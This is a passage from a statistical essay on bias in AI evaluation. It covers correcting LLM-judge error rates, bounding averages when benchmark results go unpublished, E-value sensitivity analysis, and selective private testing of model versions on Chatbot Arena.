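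Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the prediction-powered estimate has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate unless the judge is perfect. They also tested both on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, treating 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. The Rogan-Gladen intervals are too wide to be useful.

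But those judges were weak, and the sample contained only 41 to 49 votes per comparison. By my arithmetic, the human votes alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide. PPI++ avoided the damage caused by Rogan-Gladen, but the judges seem to have added little or nothing to the human votes.

Rogan-Gladen's advantage is that the labelled sample need not have the same success rate as the test. If a model gets 50% of the test right, the judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.7 accepts 60% of its answers. Suppose the labelled answers come from a harder set on which only 25% are correct. The judge overstates the success rate on that set by 20 points, and subtracting this from 60% gives a prediction-powered estimate of 40%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 50%, provided that the judge's two error rates are the same on both sets. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in simulations and prefer Rogan-Gladen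 for that reason.

Most prediction-powered methods assume that evaluators use a fixed or random scheme to choose which items to label, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), so they may not suit a leaderboard that picks its next comparison based on earlier votes.

### A correction in use

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. They also wanted to know how often two reviewers of the same paper raise the same criticism. There were 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, too many to do by hand, so they used GPT-5.4 as a judge.

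To measure its errors they assembled 164 pairs with known answers. The judge recognised 61 of the 70 matching pairs, a true-positive rate of 87.1%, and 91 of the 94 non-matching pairs, a true-negative rate of 96.8%. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gave these results:

| Reviewers compared | Raw rate of matches | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0% to 7.7% |
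| A human and an AI model | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

Kim and colleagues report that AI reviewers overlap with each other roughly six times as much as humans do. The raw ratio is about 3.5, so the correction accounts for much of that figure. The correction depends heavily on the three non-matching pairs that the judge got wrong. With one such mistake, the corrected human overlap would be 5.7% and the ratio about 4. With five, the overlap would be 0.8% and the ratio more than 20. AI reviewers clearly repeat each other more than humans do, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

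The judge's measured error rates also may not apply to the scores being corrected. The 164 pairs came from criticisms that experts had singled out as unique and from others that the researchers matched by hand, so they may be clearer cases than a random draw. None of the pairs compared two human reviews, where the correction matters most. The researchers call it "a plausible but untested assumption" that the error rates carry over, but they published the counts, the formula and the raw rates, so anyone can redo the calculation.

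### Weak judges, rare failures and disputed labels

Statisticians call the denominator, $T_+ + T_- - 1$, Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by $J$ magnifies every error in the numerator, so one point of error in the apparent rate becomes 1.25 points when $J$ is 0.8 and 10 points when it is 0.1. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with $T_+$ and $T_-$ both at 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

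Too few labels can also produce impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether the items a model recommends exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the true-negative rate was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Safety evaluators often look for rare failures, which require an extremely high true-negative rate. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) estimates that only 25% of its strongest judge's warnings would be real if 1% of cases contained a fault, and 63% if 5% did. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports involving pregnant women, warns that when about one report in a thousand is a true case, the corrected count is meaningless unless the true-negative rate is almost perfect. The researchers avoided this problem by correcting only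 a subset of reports in which true cases were far more common.

The correction also relies on the human labels being right. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a model labelled 23.3% of Arabic posts about cryptocurrency as educational. The corrected share was 19.5% using the study's reference labels, 12.7% using one annotator's labels and 24.0% using the other's. Labellers may also defer to the judge they are checking. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, which probably made the judge look more accurate than it was.

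### Error rates that change from model to model

If a judge had the same error rates on every model's answers, an evaluator could measure those rates once and use them to correct every score on a leaderboard. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this approach on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. The questions have an answer key, so the true scores are known. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

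On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler estimated this gap with two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, and for the shared correction used only labels for Qwen's answers:

| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points (95% interval) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
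| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw verdicts wrongly put Qwen ahead, and the shared correction made its lead about two to three times as large, with intervals that still excluded zero. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It accepted 69.9% of all Gemma's answers, and correcting that figure with Qwen's rates gives (0.699 + 0.395 − 1)/0.383, or about 25%, compared with Gemma's true score of 76.6%.

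Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was more than 100 points wide because $J$ for Gemma's answers was only 0.09. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right with the same total number of labels as the shared correction, but it overstated the gap's size, and one of its two intervals did not contain the true value.

Fiedler recommends comparing $J$ between the models before sharing error rates, but with a few hundred labels this check can easily miss a difference large enough to distort the corrected gap. In biology it would have given a clear warning. On the maths questions, the difference in $J$ was within random error for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero, although the true gap was only 0.3 points.

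The models were small and the grading task was difficult, so these results are closer to a stress test than to typical practice. Better judges reduce the problem but do not remove it. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of one model's correct answers and rejects 80% of its incorrect ones. On a second model's answers, it rejects the same share of incorrect ones but accepts only 85% of correct ones. If the second model's true score is 70%, correcting it with the first model's rates gives 65%, an error large enough to reverse the order of two models that are four points apart.

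### A gate that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The evaluators count defects, so the true-positive rate here is the share of real defects that the automatic check catches. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check that decides whether the agent passes flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

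When the apparent rate is zero, the numerator of the formula is $T_- - 1$, which is zero or negative whatever the true rate is, so the correction cannot recover the defects. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the check had flagged 10% of conversations, the formula would have given a true rate between 29% and 56%. This assumes that the check catches 18% to 22% of defects and has a true-negative rate between 0.95 and 1. They had not measured the true-negative rate, and they describe the result as an order of magnitude only.

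The judge noticed more than the zero suggests. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but the notes had no effect because the developers had set the final check to fail only on crashes and a few fixed rules. This was a design fault in one product, and fixing it would give the estimator usable data. An outsider could not have identified the fault from the zero alone.

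### What the defenders reply

The most direct reply is to test whether the error rates carry over to each model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) calibrates a judge on one system's answers and then checks a small labelled sample from each new system. If the judge's average error has shifted, the evaluator recalibrates or declines to report a score. On 4,961 Arena prompts, the calibration carried over to three other systems but not to a fourth, deliberately unhelpful one, whose calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on average. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that the check can detect disagreement with a stronger model, which may differ from human judgment. Checking every model also removes much of the saving from sharing error rates.

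Another reply is that comparisons may be accurate even when the individual scores are not. A judge that catches 60% of real cases and raises no false alarms would turn true rates of 10% and 5% into 6% and 3%, and the first would still be twice the second. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) relies on this argument. Its judge rarely raised false alarms but missed many cases, so the study treats its figure of 10.91% as a minimum and puts more weight on odds ratios. The argument works only if the judge misses the same share of cases in every group, and Fiedler's biology results show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

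Other researchers build the judge's errors into a statistical test. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the error rates on a small labelled set and adjusts the test so that uncertainty in those estimates does not raise the chance of a false positive. A careful analysis will often be inconclusive. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two experimental conditions separately and found that the difference between them could be anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points, a range too wide to support a headline claim. Correction is still useful when it prevents an unsupported claim, which is probably a more common result than a precise corrected score.

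*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses the correction more cautiously. Its judge flags too many violations, so the paper reports the judge's raw estimate alongside a minimum based on violations that a program verified, and presents the corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis. That seems right when the error rates come from a small pilot. The corrected score should be the main result when the judge is strong, the outcome is common, and humans have labeled a few hundred randomly chosen outputs from each model. If the judge is weak, it is better to use the human labels alone.

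### What an evaluation would have to publish

For each model, a reader needs the judge's raw acceptance rate and, from a random sample of the model's answers, how many correct and how many wrong answers the judge accepted and rejected. The reader also needs to know who labelled the sample and whether they could see the judge's verdict. Fiedler would add intervals for the error rates and for the difference in $J$ between any two models an evaluator compares.

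Few evaluations provide error rates measured on the evaluated model's own answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says that most either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply ad hoc fixes such as combining several prompts. Outsiders who want to correct a published score then have to regrade the answers themselves, if the developer has released them, or borrow error rates measured on another model's answers, which caused the problem in the biology test.

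## The case for reporting only the range the data allow

Correcting a score requires a measured error rate, and for some biases nobody outside the developer can measure one. If a developer runs 40 benchmarks and publishes 10, outsiders have no results to regrade for the other 30. The economist Charles Manski has studied this kind of problem since the 1980s, mostly in surveys and medical research. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) recommends that researchers first report every value that fits the data, with no assumption about the missing part. They should then add assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see how much each one narrows the range and decide whether they believe it. Economists call this approach partial identification.

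### The width of the range

Suppose the 40 benchmarks count equally, the 10 published scores average 80%, and a reader wants the average over all 40. Let $p$ be the published share, $m$ the published mean and $u$ the unknown mean of the unpublished scores. The overall mean is

$$\mu = pm + (1-p)u.$$

All the reader knows about $u$ is that it lies between 0 and 1. Putting in those two values gives the no-assumption bounds:

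$$pm \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; pm + (1-p).$$

The bounds are $1-p$ apart, where $p$ is the share of benchmarks published. Here the overall mean lies between 20%, if the model failed every task in the unpublished benchmarks, and 95%, if it solved them all. Any value in between is also possible. If the developer had run 400 benchmarks and published 100, the range would still be 75 points wide.

Even these bounds require the reader to trust the ten published scores and to know that the developer ran 40 benchmarks. Someone who has no idea how many other scores exist can say almost nothing about the overall mean. The bounds also apply only to the 40 benchmarks, which may differ from the target population of tasks.

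Comparing two models is harder. Suppose a second developer runs the same 40 benchmarks and publishes scores for the same ten, with a mean of 60%. The 20-point gap on those ten adds 5 points to the overall gap, and the other 30 benchmarks could add or subtract up to 75, so the overall gap lies anywhere between −70 and +80 points. If the gap on the published benchmarks stayed at 20 points, both developers would have to publish at least 34 of the 40 scores for the bounds to show which model was ahead.

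Surveys have the same problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives the response rate of the main US household survey in July 2025 as 67.1%, so the bounds for a yes-or-no question are about 33 percentage points wide. Recent US election polls commonly have response rates below 2%, which makes the bounds more than 98 points wide.

### What each assumption buys

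| Assumption about the 30 unpublished scores | Overall mean | Width in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% to 95% | 75 |
| On average no better than the published ones | 20% to 80% | 60 |
| Also at most 10 points worse on average | 72.5% to 80% | 7.5 |
| On average the same as the published ones | 80% | 0 |

Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" describes the trade: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained."

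The assumption that unpublished results are no better than published ones is fairly plausible if developers prefer to announce good news. But it could be wrong if, for example, a developer leaves out benchmarks on which every model now scores 98% because they no longer impress anyone. Accepting the assumption lowers the top of the range by 15 points.

The 10-point limit removes another 52.5 points and has much less support. Dominitz and Manski call such a limit a bounded-variation assumption, and use it to restrict how far people who ignore a poll can differ from people who answer. The reader has to supply the limit, and nearly all of the precision in the third row comes from it. A limit of 20 points would put the bottom of the range at 65%, and a limit of 30 would put it at 57.5%.

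Researchers call the assumption in the last row "missing at random". It would be credible if the developer had chosen the ten benchmarks at random. Manski thinks it rarely is when researchers only observe a population, though they often make the assumption because it produces a single number. He also sees no serious reason to think that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, even if this one looks like the simplest. In the benchmark example, if the unpublished scores are no better than the published ones, 80% is the highest possible value.

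Assumptions can also allow several incomplete studies to be combined. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records put their patients' chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If the true chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so between 50% and 60%. The 40% to 70% range, though the narrowest, does not affect this result. Three laboratories that each lose some runs to crashes could combine their ranges in the same way if they test the same model, with the same elicitation, on random samples of the same tasks.

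A language model's estimates can be useful even if they are not very accurate. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, study customer ratings, which many customers never leave. They have a language model read each support conversation and estimate how satisfied the customer was. They assume only that, among otherwise similar customers with the same true rating, this estimate is unrelated to whether the customer left a rating. In partly simulated data with real conversations, the ranges the data allowed became about 89% narrower. The assumption is hard to check because that requires the ratings customers never gave.

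An outsider could try something similar by running cheap versions of the 30 unpublished benchmarks. The outsider would have to assume that the developer chose what to publish based on its own scores, and that the results of the cheap versions are unrelated to that choice once those scores are taken into account.

### Judges that agree with each other

Grading without human labels is a more extreme missing-data problem, because the truth is missing for every answer. Evaluators often ask one language model the same question several times, or ask several models, and treat agreement as a sign that the verdict is right. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that the votes alone leave the true rate unidentified, so it could be anything from 0 to 100%.

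The proof is short. Let $\theta$ be the share of answers that are correct. The share of answers that receive a particular pattern of votes $r$ is

$$\pi(r) = (1-\theta)f_0(r) + \theta f_1(r),$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the shares of wrong and correct answers that receive that pattern. If the judges treat correct and wrong answers alike, $f_0$ and $f_1$ both equal $\pi$, and the equation holds for every value of $\theta$.

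For example, suppose three judges all accept the same 70 answers out of 100 and reject the other 30. They could be perfect judges of a model that got 70 answers right. The same votes could also come from judges reacting to a confident writing style unrelated to correctness. In that case the model might have got only 20 answers right, and the judges accepted 14 of those along with 56 of the 80 wrong ones.

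Assuming that correct answers get at least as many votes on average as wrong ones does not help, because the two could still get the same number. Collecting more votes does not help either. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that, without stronger assumptions, any method that always gives valid 95% intervals must return the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

Agreement would be better evidence if the judges made their mistakes independently, but language models share training data, benchmarks and alignment methods. In the paper's data on toxic text, three models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2) labelled 1,000 responses that experts had also judged. Each model wrongly flagged between 13% and 15% of the harmless responses. If their errors were independent, all three would have flagged the same harmless response about 0.3% of the time, but they did so 4.3% of the time. All three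 missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses, about three times as many as expected with independent errors.

What narrows the range is calibration from outside, such as a set of human labels showing that a judge accepts at least a share $a$ of correct answers and rejects at least a share $b$ of wrong ones. If the judge accepts a share $w$ of all answers, then

$$\frac{w+b-1}{b} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{w}{a}.$$

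GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses. It caught 79.5% of the toxic ones and cleared 87.1% of the harmless ones. Together, these rates put the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%; the experts put it at 65%. Allowing for sampling error in GPT-4's measured rates widens the range to 46.8% to 74.4%. An analyst who had kept only the number of votes for each response, and not which model cast them, would get a wider range still, 34.8% to 73.1%. Claude-2 caught only 34.5% of the toxic responses, but its vote would count as much as GPT-4's.

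The Rogan-Gladen formula uses the same two rates and gives a single figure. The bounds are more cautious because they treat the rates as minimums, so they hold if the judge does better on new material but fail if it does worse. In Fiedler's biology test, using Mistral Large's rates on Qwen's answers as minimums for its rates on Gemma's answers gives a range of 24% to 71%, which excludes Gemma's true score of 76.6%.

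### Ranges against probability distributions

Probabilistic bias analysis can avoid such wide ranges by putting a probability distribution (a prior) on whatever the data do not show. Dominitz and Manski object that researchers usually have little credible basis for choosing a prior. They consider a prior chosen without such a basis another case of "incredible certitude", Manski's term for conclusions that sound more certain than the evidence allows.

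A prior can add certainty that nobody intended. In the example of the 40 benchmarks, two analysts both say they know nothing about the 30 unpublished scores. One gives the average of those scores a uniform distribution from 0 to 100%, and gets a 95% interval of 22% to 93% for the overall mean. The other gives each of the 30 scores its own independent uniform distribution, so high and low scores mostly cancel and the interval shrinks to about 50% to 65%. The second analyst has in effect assumed that the developer's choice of which scores to publish did not push the unpublished ones up or down together. That assumption is in doubt, and nobody can tell from the published scores which analyst is right.

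Greenland (2010) replies in *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources* that a range is also a kind of prior, and often a worse one. Greenland points out that sharp limits may exclude values that are plausible and perhaps correct, while limits wide enough to be safe may make the result useless in practice. A range also doesn't distinguish between the values inside it, so the 10-point limit has the same fault that Lash and colleagues find in uniform distributions.

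The blog post *all statistical conclusions require assumptions* (2019) makes the claim in its title in reply to a paper arguing that it is more rational to admit lacking the information for a prior than to pretend to have it. Manski would agree with the post's claim, since partial identification starts from the principle that data yield conclusions only when combined with assumptions. The disagreement is about how strong those assumptions should be. Greenland treats each analysis as only one example of what someone might plausibly infer.

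A simulation by Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, puts numbers on the choice. They simulated surveys of 500 people in which typically about a third did not respond. The analyst sets limits on how far non-respondents can differ from respondents. If half of the respondents have some condition, the limits allow anywhere from 12% to 88% of the non-respondents to have it. One method puts a uniform prior between the limits, and the other reports a range that is valid for every value between them. The table shows how often each method's 95% interval contained the truth:

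| Where the true difference lies | Missing at random | Uniform prior | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere between the limits, with equal probability | 42% | 95% | 99% |
| Always at the upper limit | 9% | 71% | 95% |
| Anywhere between limits 50% wider | 30% | 80% | 93% |
| Average width of the interval, in points | 11 | 28 | 33 |

Assuming that the data are missing at random does badly throughout. Using a prior gives a somewhat shorter interval than the range, and that interval has its stated coverage if the truth behaves like a draw from the prior. Gustafson and Greenland do not say that either method is better, but the second row is the worrying one for selective publication. A developer who picks its best results pushes the truth towards one end of the range, where reporting the range is much safer than relying on the prior.

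Priors are easier to justify when analysts can learn from a track record. In another of Gustafson and Greenland's simulations, which had no missing data, intervals from a badly chosen prior contained the truth less than 80% of the time, but coverage rose quickly towards 95% as the analyst added results from earlier studies. Evaluators could build a similar record of a judge's error rates. For unpublished benchmarks, they would need many cases in which the missing scores later came out.

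### Too wide to use?

The complaint that these ranges are too wide is older than the modern theory. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested calculating the largest error that non-response could cause in a survey. Cochran later played the idea down because it gave values too large to be useful.

Manski answers that a wide range is a finding, and that researchers should accept it. An analyst can always get a precise answer by changing the question. "The model averages 80% on these ten benchmarks" is exact and true, but the reader asked about all 40. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) says economists often blame incentives for overconfident reporting, and concludes that such reporting has appeal in limited contexts at most. Weak assumptions also give a result that people who disagree about stronger ones can all accept.

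A precise result can lead to wrong decisions if it hides missing data. *ParEvalLayer* (2026) examines comparisons between two systems when evaluators run only a quarter of the tasks in an agent benchmark. When tasks were chosen uniformly from SWE-bench Lite and AppWorld, the subset failed to cover the required groups of tasks 99.96% of the time. On tau-bench, a method that favoured cheap tasks used only 11.5% of the full cost, but it rejected a real lead in four of five cases at a 5-point threshold and in both cases at a 10-point threshold. The paper recommends reporting unresolved comparisons separately so that readers don't mistake an incomplete test for a finished one.

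### Making a decision with a range

A company that has to choose a model cannot leave the comparison unresolved. Suppose it is choosing between model A, whose developer published scores on 10 of 40 benchmarks, with a mean of 80%, and model B, whose developer published scores on all 40, with a mean of 50%. Assume for simplicity that each model would do as well on the company's work as on the 40 benchmarks.

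Decision theorists agree that the company should discard any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. With no assumption about the unpublished scores, A's true mean could be anything from 20% to 95%, so this rule does not settle the matter. Manski describes three ways to continue:

- **Worst case (maximin).** The company picks the option with the best guaranteed result. B guarantees 50% and A only 20%, so it picks B.
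- **Least regret (minimax regret).** Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best choice in hindsight. Choosing A could cost 50 − 20 = 30 points, and choosing B could cost 95 − 50 = 45 points, so the company picks A.
- **Highest expected value.** The company puts a probability distribution on the unpublished scores. It picks A if it expects them to average more than 40%, since 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50.

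If the company can divide its work, it can reduce its largest possible regret further. Manski's formula for the share that goes to B is

$$\frac{U_B - L_A}{(U_B - L_A)+(U_A - L_B)} = \frac{30}{30+45} = 40\%,$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest possible means of each model. With 60% of the work going to A, the company loses 0.6 × 30 = 18 points if A turns out to be terrible and 0.4 × 45 = 18 points if A turns out to be excellent. Dividing the work makes some error certain but keeps it small.

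Assumptions about the unpublished scores change the decision as well as the range:

| Assumption about A's unpublished scores | A's range | Worst case | Least regret | Least regret if the work can be divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% to 95% | B | A | 60% to A |
| On average no better than the published ones | 20% to 80% | B | Tie | 50% to A |
| Also at most 10 points worse on average | 72.5% to 80% | A | A | All to A |

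Defenders of priors can fairly object to the first row. The 45 points of possible regret from choosing B arise only if A scored 100% on all 30 benchmarks that its developer did not report, which nobody believes. Worst-case and least-regret decisions depend entirely on the ends of the range, where the least plausible values usually are. Manski can reply that the company should add its disbelief as an assumption, and in the second row the case for A over B does weaken to a tie. That works for beliefs with a definite limit, but not for a belief such as "probably a little worse, but I wouldn't rule out a lot worse", which is easy to express as a probability distribution.

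The two camps disagree less than the argument suggests. Manski accepts maximising expected value when the decision-maker finds a distribution credible, and he calls the three rules "reasonable" rather than optimal. A company that knows the developer well could defend a distribution. A regulator that must justify its decision to people who distrust the developer will find a range easier to defend, though a worst-case rule with a wide range may give it the same answer every time. For example, if a safety rule applies to any model that might average above 90%, a developer that publishes ten scores of 80% and withholds 30 would always fall under it, because the model's average could be as high as 95%.

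Such a rule would also change what developers want to publish. A customer who judges models by the worst case counts every unpublished score as zero, so each extra 60% score that A's developer published would raise the bottom of A's range by 1.5 points. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities would count every unpublished score as 100%, so publishing the same score would lower the top of the range by one point.

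## The case for stating how much hidden selection a result can survive

In the third response, the analyst reports the tipping point, and readers judge whether a bias large enough to overturn the conclusion is believable. The analyst doesn't have to choose a value or a range for the bias parameter.

Suppose a buyer needs a model that solves at least 75% of a set of tasks, and the published score is 80%. Leaked answers may have turned a share $\ell$ of the model's failures into passes. If the true rate were 75%, the score would be $75 + 25\ell$, which equals 80 when $\ell$ is 0.2. The model therefore meets the buyer's standard unless leaks turned more than a fifth of its failures into passes. The buyer can calculate this threshold without knowing the real share, but it is useful only to someone with a sense of how plausible a share that large is.

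### From file drawers to E-values

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal made the idea well known in 1979. Researchers tend to publish studies that find an effect and leave the rest in a file drawer. Rosenthal calculated how many unseen studies, showing no effect on average, would make the combined result of the published ones statistically insignificant. If $n$ published studies have $z$-values (each effect divided by its standard error) that add up to $\sum z$, the number is

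$$N = \frac{(\sum z)^2}{1.645^2} - n,$$

where 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Ten studies with a $z$ of 1.5 each could survive 73 hidden studies but not 74.

That reassurance depends on the hidden studies averaging zero. If researchers held back their worst results, and those averaged −0.5, 14 hidden studies would be enough.

The best-known version in epidemiology deals with confounding. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, use a study in which babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk. The study did not adjust for smoking, which may be more common among mothers who use formula and may also raise the risk of these deaths. Let $RR_{EU}$ be the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder differs between the two feeding groups, and $RR_{UD}$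 the largest ratio by which the confounder changes the risk of death. Confounding can then inflate the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most

$$B = \frac{RR_{EU} \times RR_{UD}}{RR_{EU} + RR_{UD} - 1}.$$

If smoking were twice as common among mothers who used formula and multiplied the risk of death by four, $B$ would be 8/5 = 1.6. The true risk ratio would be at least 3.9/1.6, or about 2.4.

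A reader who distrusts the two and the four can ask how large both would have to be to explain the whole result. Setting them to the same value $x$, and $B$ to the observed risk ratio $RR$, gives $x^2/(2x-1) = RR$. The solution is the E-value:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}.$$

For a risk ratio of 3.9, the E-value is about 7.3. A confounder related to both feeding and death by a factor of 7.3 each could explain the result, but one with weaker links to both could not. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to "no effect". Here that end is 1.8, with an E-value of 3.0. A reported link between breastfeeding and lower rates of childhood leukaemia looks much more fragile. Its p-value was below 0.001, but its E-value is only 1.8, or 1.4 for the interval.

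Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, extend the approach to people missing from a study. Their example is a Brazilian study that missed pregnancies ending in miscarriage or abortion. It found an odds ratio of 73.1 between Zika infection in pregnancy and babies with abnormally small heads. The bound multiplies two factors of the same form as $B$, one for infected and one for uninfected women, so it has four parameters. If all four are equal, each would have to reach 16.6 to explain the result, or 6.7 to explain the lower confidence limit of 13.0. They consider that very unlikely.

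They also tried more plausible values, between 1.5 and 2, which reduced the odds ratio only to 48.4. *SelectionBias* (2023), which describes software for these bounds, warns that the parameters can be hard to specify when many variables affect selection.

### The argument over E-values

Researchers rarely use E-values to cast doubt on their own work. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that reported 516 E-values between them. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings.

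Critics also object to the E-value itself, which is a transformation of the risk ratio and contains no information about which confounders exist. Ioannidis and colleagues argued that a high E-value may give false comfort, because dozens of weak confounders can add up to a strong one. Greenland argued that researchers may be needlessly alarmed by a low E-value, because adjusting for measured factors such as age often removes much of the bias from unmeasured ones.

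Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, show how E-values can err in either direction. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study the link between anti-inflammatory drugs and later psychiatric diagnoses, and treated 14 measured factors as the complete set of confounders. Adjusting for all 14 gave a risk ratio of 1.15, and adjusting for none gave 1.24, so the bias was only 7%. The E-value for the unadjusted result was 1.79.

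Sjölander and Greenland could also calculate the two parameters that the E-value refers to, which are unknown in a real study. The parameters were at least 9.9 and 261. They were this large because each is a maximum over every combination of the 14 factors, including very rare ones. A reader who knew those values would have concluded that the true risk ratio could be as low as 0.13. The parameters can be very large when the bias is small, so comparing them with an E-value reveals little about the bias.

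A result can look safe against each bias separately and still be vulnerable to all of them together. Confounding alone would need ratios of about 7.5 (the E-value) to explain a risk ratio of 4. The eAppendix to *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* calculates that ratios of only 1.89 are enough if confounding, selection and misclassification all bias the result in the same direction.

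VanderWeele and Ding answer some of these points. Because the formula fixes the E-value, an analyst cannot pick convenient parameters to make a result look robust. The E-value refers only to confounding left after adjusting for the measured factors, so a value of 2.5 is more reassuring in a study that adjusted thoroughly. A confounder of that strength could explain away the result, but would not necessarily do so.

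In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accept that people misuse the E-value, but point out that papers without it often ignore unmeasured confounding. Blum and colleagues had also examined 69 such papers from the same journals, and 52 did not discuss it. This is a fair defence of doing some sensitivity analysis but a weaker one of the E-value, because readers still need outside evidence about how strong the bias is likely to be.

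Another flaw of an E-value for a benchmark is that it would depend on whether we compare success rates or failure rates. If one model solves 80% of tasks and another solves 70%, the ratio of their success rates is 1.14, which gives an E-value of 1.5. The ratio of their failure rates is 1.5, which gives an E-value of 2.4. The measure also doesn't fit a common form of selection in AI, where a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes the best score.

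### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena rates models using people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of two million of these contests. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

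"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some providers could test many versions privately on the Arena and publish only the score of the version they preferred. It identifies 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta tested all 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Including the Arena's separate board for image tasks raises Meta's total to 43. The paper reports finding no private models from academic laboratories.

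Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they estimated the advantage in two other ways. They first simulated a family of versions with an average rating of 1200. The paper gives the gain from publishing the best version as about 100 points with 10 versions, but about 50 points with 20. These figures conflict, because testing more versions should increase the gain.

In the second, a live experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

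In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the board, disputes the paper's conclusions. It says the size of the simulated gain comes from an arbitrarily chosen variance, and that the confidence intervals for the two identical copies overlapped. Its own analysis puts the boost at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users vote. LMArena adds that any provider may test as many versions as the system can handle, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

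### Why the best of several tries scores too high

Some of this dispute can be settled with a short formula. Suppose a developer tests $k$ equally good versions and publishes the highest score. Each score differs from the true rate because of luck in which questions the test contains. Part of that luck is common to all the versions, for example if the questions happen to suit their shared training. Choosing among them gains nothing from the common part, because it raises or lowers every score together. The developer gains only from the luck that differs between versions. If any two scores have correlation $\rho$, the expected inflation is

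$$SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho} \times m_k,$$

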